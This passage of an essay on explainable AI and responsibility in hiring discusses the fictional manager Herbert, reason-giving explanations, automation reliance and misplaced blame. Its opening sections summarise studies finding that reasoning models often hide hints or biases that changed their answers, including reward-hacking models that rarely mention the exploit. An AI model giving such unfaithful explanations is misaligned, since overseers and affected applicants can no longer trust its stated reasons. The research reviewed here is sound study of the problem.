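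*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., Anthropic, 2025) reports a test of this kind on reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. The researchers added hints to multiple-choice questions and checked whether the chain of thought mentioned using a hint that had changed the model's answer. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), it did so 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. In a related experiment, models trained to exploit hints for reward mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

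Young repeated the main test on 12 models with openly available weights. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then with each of six hints pointing to a wrong answer. One hint said that a Stanford professor favored that answer, and another that the model itself had chosen it before. In 10,276 cases the model switched to the wrong answer, and it acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. For the hint about the model's own earlier choice, the overall rate was 35.5%.

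The higher figures don't establish that models have become more honest. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in this test, and Young attributes the difference from 39% partly to more explicit hints and a broader definition of acknowledgment. A different way of judging the same 10,276 cases raised the overall rate to 82.6%. More generally, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) says that researchers measure faithfulness by proxies that rest on different assumptions, and that their conclusions can vary with the model and the task.

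Which text Herbert reads also matters. In a rougher comparison based on keywords, Young found an acknowledgment of the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. A manager who saw only the final answer would usually miss the real influence, even when the model had stated it in its chain of thought.

These hints are artificial, but Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, found similar omissions in realistic decisions about hiring, loans and university admissions. They gave seven language models pairs of applications that differed in one characteristic and compared the decisions. They counted a characteristic as unstated if the model cited it in at most 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

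Two loan applications differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one, giving the applicant's debts relative to income as the reason. It approved the other with the explanation that his creditworthiness outweighed the same debts. Across 2,500 applications, the model approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and its explanations mentioned religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision changed.

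In the hiring task, gender and race had unstated effects of about three to five percentage points. These effects favored women and Black applicants, the opposite of what happened to April, but the explanations would be just as misleading if the effects were reversed. The debt figures were true, and a loan officer could reasonably have cited them, so nothing in either explanation would have made a reader suspicious. In many other cases the models' explanations did mention the characteristic, so stated reasons sometimes reveal a bias.

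Other tests measure whether the reasons a model does cite made any difference. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, asked small models to choose among possible answers to a quiz question, each with a short profile, and to say what a rejected option's profile lacked. About 32% of these claims were false, because the profile contained the supposedly missing fact. Where the fact was missing, Rastogi added it and asked again.

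With three models, the addition changed the choice more than an irrelevant sentence of similar length did. There was no clear difference with three other models, or with the first three when they had six options instead of four. An irrelevant sentence also had more effect on the option criticized in the model's stated reason than on an option not mentioned there. Some of the changes may therefore have had little to do with the stated reason.

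Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, put 150 medical exam questions to six models and asked for the clinical facts behind each answer. They then removed the cited facts from the question one at a time, and the answer changed for only 23.3% of the facts. When they asked the same question ten times, the models mostly repeated their answers but cited largely different facts each time, though some of these may have been the same finding reworded.

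The 23.3% is weaker evidence of false reasons than it looks, because a reason can count towards a decision without being necessary for it. If April, in the invented example, had no bribe on her file and spoke a language worth +2, her total would be 9. Removing any one of her experience, Yale or the language would still leave at least 5, so the system would hire her anyway, even though all three counted. Easy cases may contain several signs that are each enough on their own, which might also explain why cited facts did worse in this test when the answer was correct (21%) than when it was wrong (40%). Bolla and colleagues suspect instead that the models take shortcuts and make up reasons afterwards.

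None of these studies covers the strongest models of late 2026, which may do better or worse. For the models they do cover, a stated reason is sometimes true, but Herbert can't tell from the explanation alone whether it is. He can test it on April's own file by changing her name, her university or her zip code and running the model several times. If changing one detail reliably changes the recommendation, that detail mattered, whether or not the explanation mentioned it. If the recommendation stays the same, he still can't rule out discrimination. The university and the zip code may each be enough to lower her ranking, so he would also have to change both together.

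## Does being given reasons make the decision-maker responsible?

If the hiring system gives Herbert its true reasons, and these openly include April's race, he is accountable for following the advice anyway, which closes the responsibility gap. The Lamarr Institute's *That wasn't me!* reaches the same conclusion about recruiters.

Few explanations will be that blunt. In *Is Explainable AI Responsible AI?* (2025), Isaac Taylor finds that existing XAI techniques are significantly limited in how far they can close the responsibility gap. He concludes that keeping people responsible may take different techniques in different circumstances, and perhaps new ones. Baum and colleagues can accept much of this, because they also ask for something that existing techniques don't fully supply. Problems that would remain even if Herbert received a perfect reason explanation are harder for them to answer.

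### When the reasons favor nobody

Baum and colleagues say that Herbert can weigh the system's reasons against his own and so resolve his disagreement with it. Discussing Herbert's case in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, Kozlovski (2025) doubts that weighing always gives a result. Sometimes the reasons show neither that one option is better nor that the options are equally good. Kozlovski calls this "reasons underdetermination" and borrows an example from the philosopher Joseph Raz, in which a person must commit for life either to the law or to playing the clarinet. Perhaps neither career is better for him, yet nobody would seriously say that they have exactly the same value.

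Slightly improving one option shows how this kind of choice differs from a tie. If the two careers were exactly equal, a small rise in lawyers' pay would make law the better choice, but for most people it would not settle the choice. Herbert may face the same kind of choice between April and Abigail, the applicant who gets the job in Kozlovski's version of the story. If April has better experience and Abigail is more likely to stay, another month of experience for April would not decide the matter.

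Ranking software still has to put either April or Abigail first. Suppose it scores April 8 out of 10 for experience and 4 for her likelihood of staying, and gives Abigail 5 and 8. If experience counts for 60% of the total, April wins by 6.4 to 6.2. If the two count equally, Abigail wins by 6.5 to 6. An explanation can report the weights truthfully, and Herbert can see that he disagrees with the system only about them. But he can't learn from it which weights are correct, because perhaps no exact weights are. Kozlovski worries that precise weights give such a decision a structure it doesn't have. He adds that a system may use hundreds of variables that each contribute a little, in which case any short list of reasons could mislead.

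Comparing reasons will not resolve every disagreement, but this does less damage to the claim about responsibility. Baum and colleagues argued that without an explanation, either of Herbert's choices would be arbitrary, so he would not be directly responsible. If "arbitrary" only meant that the reasons favor neither option, nobody would be responsible for choosing the law over the clarinet, which is absurd. Herbert is excused because he doesn't know what counted against April in the system's assessment. Once he knows, he can choose between two acceptable applicants and be fully responsible for his choice.

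Kozlovski largely agrees about accountability. He thinks an explanation may be enough for it, mainly because it can show that the decision does not rest on clearly bad reasons. This may concede too much. Where several choices are acceptable, a decision-maker can still choose between them out of prejudice. Herbert could prefer the white applicant every time, citing experience in one case and loyalty in the next, and every reason he gave would be true and respectable. A biased system could do the same. Someone could catch either of them only by comparing many decisions and checking whether the weight given to each reason stays the same when the applicants' races change.

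Kozlovski thinks answerability is harder. He imagines an AI meal planner that recommends a banana instead of a pear because the banana is creamy. The user asks whether creaminess is better than sweetness, or soft fruit better than crunchy fruit. The planner denies both and repeats that creaminess is a reason to choose the banana. This baffles the user, because creaminess counts in the banana's favor but does not explain why the planner chose it over the pear. In Kozlovski's more serious example, a doctor follows a recommendation to give an organ to one patient when the case for another is equally good. If the system's only stated reason is the first patient's age, the doctor cannot justify the choice without knowing what trade-offs the designers built in.

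April could make the same complaint. "Abigail is more likely to stay" is a reason to hire Abigail, but it does not explain why staying outweighed April's experience. A manager without any software might not be able to say more either. Kozlovski describes the philosopher Ruth Chang's proposal that when neither option is better, a person can commit herself to one of them, and the commitment gives her a new reason to choose it. On this view, Herbert could tell April that he decided to put stability first for this post. She might disagree, but he would be answering for his own decision.

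He can only do this if he knows there was a choice to make. If the system simply ranked April's 6.4 above Abigail's 6.2, he would not see that choice. Some theorists want AI systems to make no recommendation in such cases, and Kozlovski objects that this could make them much less useful if the cases are common. Nobody has established how common they are in hiring. But a system that marked these cases and gave the reasons on both sides would be no great loss for Baum and colleagues, because they want a person to make the final decision anyway.

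### Is an explanation enough, and is it needed?

Filippo Santoni de Sio has a more general doubt about explainability. In a 2024 passage that Kozlovski quotes, he calls it one interesting element in a complex strategy against responsibility gaps, but "neither a sufficient nor a necessary condition" for addressing them.

Baum and colleagues can accept that being given reasons is insufficient for responsibility, because their epistemic condition is necessary but not sufficient. An explanation may satisfy it and still leave Herbert without the time, training or authority to act on what he knows. They also word their claims cautiously, writing that explanations "facilitate" responsible decisions and that reason-giving XAI is "often" the most suitable way to make sure that somebody can be held responsible.

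An audit can give the person in the loop enough knowledge to be responsible for her own decision, although Baum and colleagues hold that she needs an explanation of the recommendation. Suppose Herbert has no explanation of April's ranking but has read an audit of this system. The auditors sent it pairs of applications that differed only in race and gender, and the system usually ranked the Black woman several places lower. If Herbert then follows a surprisingly low ranking of a Black woman without checking it, he knows enough to be blameworthy. Unlike a general warning about biased software, the audit gives him a specific reason to suspect this ranking.

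An audit can therefore sometimes replace an explanation. It works less well when the system is biased only against a rare combination of traits, or when Herbert has to decide whether this ranking is one of the bad ones. In those cases he still needs the system's reasons. Santoni de Sio is right that explanations are not strictly necessary, but Baum and colleagues can still claim that explanations are often the best means available.

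### What recruiters do with advice

Everything so far assumes that Herbert pays attention. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022) tested how much attention professional recruiters pay. He hired 181 recruiters through an online platform and gave each of them 44 applications for a software engineering job. They had to decide whom to interview based only on the applicants' mathematical ability. Dell'Acqua had built the applications from an international survey that measured people's skills, so he knew which decisions were correct. Recruiters earned their usual hourly rate, about $40 on average, and a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

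He randomly assigned the recruiters to work without AI or with a system that was right 100%, about 85% or about 75% of the time. They knew how accurate their system was. They judged four applications alone and eight with its advice, learning after each one whether they had been right. They then judged the remaining 32 without feedback.

Recruiters with the better of two imperfect systems made less accurate decisions than those with the worse one. They spent less time and effort on the applications and were more likely to accept the recommendation automatically. The difference came mainly from the more experienced recruiters, which weakens the hope that experienced managers will catch the system's mistakes.

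Dell'Acqua explains the result with a simple model. Suppose a correct decision is worth 1, and careful checking guarantees that the recruiter gets it right but takes effort worth *C*. Checking is then worth 1 − *C*. After seeing the system's advice, the recruiter believes the applicant is good with probability *p*, and she checks only if *p* lies between *C* and 1 − *C*. If *C* is 0.1 and the advice leaves her 80% sure, she checks, because checking is worth 0.9 and following the advice is worth only 0.8. If a better system leaves her 95% sure, she follows its advice without checking. As the advice improves, she checks less often, and the errors she stops catching can outnumber those the better system avoids.

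In a more recent experiment, described in *No Thoughts Just AI*, Kyra Wilson and colleagues (2025) had 528 people screen resumes with the help of simulated language models that preferred applicants of certain races. According to *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), participants followed even a moderately biased model up to 90% of the time. *BiasLab* (2026) reports that people who worked without AI chose applicants from the different groups at equal rates, so participants took their racial preference from the software.

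This supports Baum and colleagues' claim that putting a person in the loop is not enough. The two experiments don't show whether reasons would have helped, because they varied the advice and not the explanation. Dell'Acqua's model suggests that an explanation could lead to more checking or less. If an explanation points to April's zip code, Herbert can check the ranking in a minute, which might lower *C* from 0.1 to 0.03. He would then check even when he was 95% sure that the system was right. But a fluent explanation could also make him surer, and then he would check less.

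Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, found that the effort of checking does matter. Their participants looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. Explanations made people less likely to accept a wrong answer when the maze was hard and the explanation made the answer easy to check. They did not help with easy mazes. Hiring resembles the hard mazes in that reading a whole file takes effort, but Herbert cannot check whether April would have been the best manager in the way that anyone can check a path through a maze by tracing it to the exit.

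Results like these also don't show how many people were at fault. Researchers often call it overreliance when someone accepts AI advice that turns out to be wrong. Jessica Hullman objected to this in a 2023 discussion on a statistics blog. If someone correctly judges that the AI is more likely to be right than she is, following it is reasonable even if it turns out to be wrong. A recruiter who accepts a bad recommendation may have been careless or unlucky, and the rate of accepted errors does not distinguish the two.

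### Being able to know and noticing

Herbert meets the epistemic condition if he is in a position to know that he is discriminating, even if he does not notice. Suppose the system displays its reasons beside April's name, and one of them is plainly her race, but Herbert clicks "reject" without reading them. He could have known what he was doing, so he cannot plead ignorance as he could when there was nothing to read. *It Is Not About AI, It's About Humans* describes the epistemic condition as a matter of what a person should know or can reasonably be expected to know. On that wording, Herbert's excuse depends on whether anyone could reasonably expect him to read the explanation.

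An AI's reasons can do much to make a hiring manager responsible for his decisions if the company sends him ten applications a week, because he has time to study them. The recruiters in Dell'Acqua's study had about an hour for 44 applications, or roughly 80 seconds each. A manager who works at that speed every day cannot study every explanation, so having the reasons on his screen does little to make him responsible. If his employer sets the pace, much of the blame for what he misses belongs to the employer.

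What April can blame the manager for also depends on whether he read the reasons. If he read that her race counted against her and rejected her anyway, he treated her as worth less than other people, whereas if he never looked, he was careless. Baum and colleagues wanted April to have someone to resent for the insult and not only for the lost job. She can fittingly resent even a careless manager for the insult, because accountability concerns a person's regard for others, and someone who doesn't bother to find out whether an applicant lost the job because of her race shows little regard for her. Her resentment should be milder, though, than if he had known.

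Vallor and Vierkant (2024), in *Find the Gap*, doubt that this focus on knowledge addresses the real problem. They call the epistemic and control conditions a "red herring" in debates about AI, because evidence from the cognitive sciences shows that people have very similar difficulties in knowing and controlling what they do without AI. Herbert might read a perfectly clear explanation and still reject April because of a prejudice he is unaware of. The system's reasons would not reveal that prejudice, but they would remove one source of ignorance and, unlike his motives, give other people something to inspect.

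### Blame in the wrong place

An explanation can also make Herbert look more responsible than he is. Madeleine Elish introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. Elish compares the nearest human operator, who absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and those behind it, to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. If a company shows its managers reasons for every ranking and one of the rankings turns out to be racist, it can say that Herbert had the information and signed anyway, without mentioning the 80 seconds.

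Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022), in *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms*, expect explanations to shift blame elsewhere. They discuss systems that explain an output after producing it. In practice, these systems often make the decision themselves, for example by determining which applications a human ever reads.

The system itself is a likely target of blame. Lima and colleagues draw on the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's view that to blame someone is to respond to the reasons behind what they did. A system that appears to give reasons for its decisions may therefore attract blame that should go to its developers. Lima and colleagues cite research in which people blamed AI systems about as much as human judges for bail decisions. That result does not depend on explanations, so the claim that explanations would increase the blame remains a prediction.

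An explanation can also make the person the system decides about seem responsible. If the company tells April that one more year of experience would have put her on the list, the outcome may seem to have been under her control. But she may have had no way to get that year, and the next version of the software may weigh experience differently. Lima and colleagues warn that designers could exploit this false impression of control to escape responsibility.

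A company could also choose, to some extent, what to tell her. Hullman reports a talk in which the computer scientist Ulrike von Luxburg distinguished cases where everyone wants an accurate explanation from cases where the party giving it has other interests. A lender that has refused a loan, for instance, gains little by revealing the real reason. Different explanation methods can explain the same output very differently, so the lender can pick a convenient explanation and still call it faithful by some definition. Herbert and his company may want an accurate explanation of a ranking while they are choosing a manager, but much less so after April has complained.

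Baum and colleagues can reply that their argument is about who deserves blame, not whom people actually blame. If Herbert had no time to read the reasons or no authority to overrule the system, he does not deserve blame, even if his employer says he does. Kozlovski reports a similar standard from work on meaningful human control, a framework for keeping people responsible for what AI systems do. Naming the safety driver of a self-driving car as the responsible person is not enough to meet this standard. She must have suitable training, and the system must allow her to act on her responsibility.

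This reply is sound, but it doesn't remove the whole difficulty. Baum and colleagues recommend a way of organizing decisions, partly for the sake of justice. If it regularly led people to blame managers who did nothing wrong, that would also be unjust and would count against the recommendation.

They have a better answer if companies keep the explanations. A record of what Herbert saw and how long he had to consider it could show that he accepted an openly racist reason. It could also show that the system gave him a misleading reason, or that he had four hundred to read that day. An investigator could then trace the fault to Herbert, the developer or the employer, which is much harder when the system gives no reasons. The company would have to keep the explanation Herbert actually saw, rather than produce a new one after April complains.

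The same approach answers part of Lima and colleagues' worry about applicants. In Baum and colleagues' proposal, the explanation goes first to the decision-maker and doesn't suggest that April controlled the result. But this answer works only if Herbert sees her application. If the software screens out most applicants before he opens the list, he has made no decision about them, and the reasons he receives for the remaining ten don't make him responsible for excluding the others.
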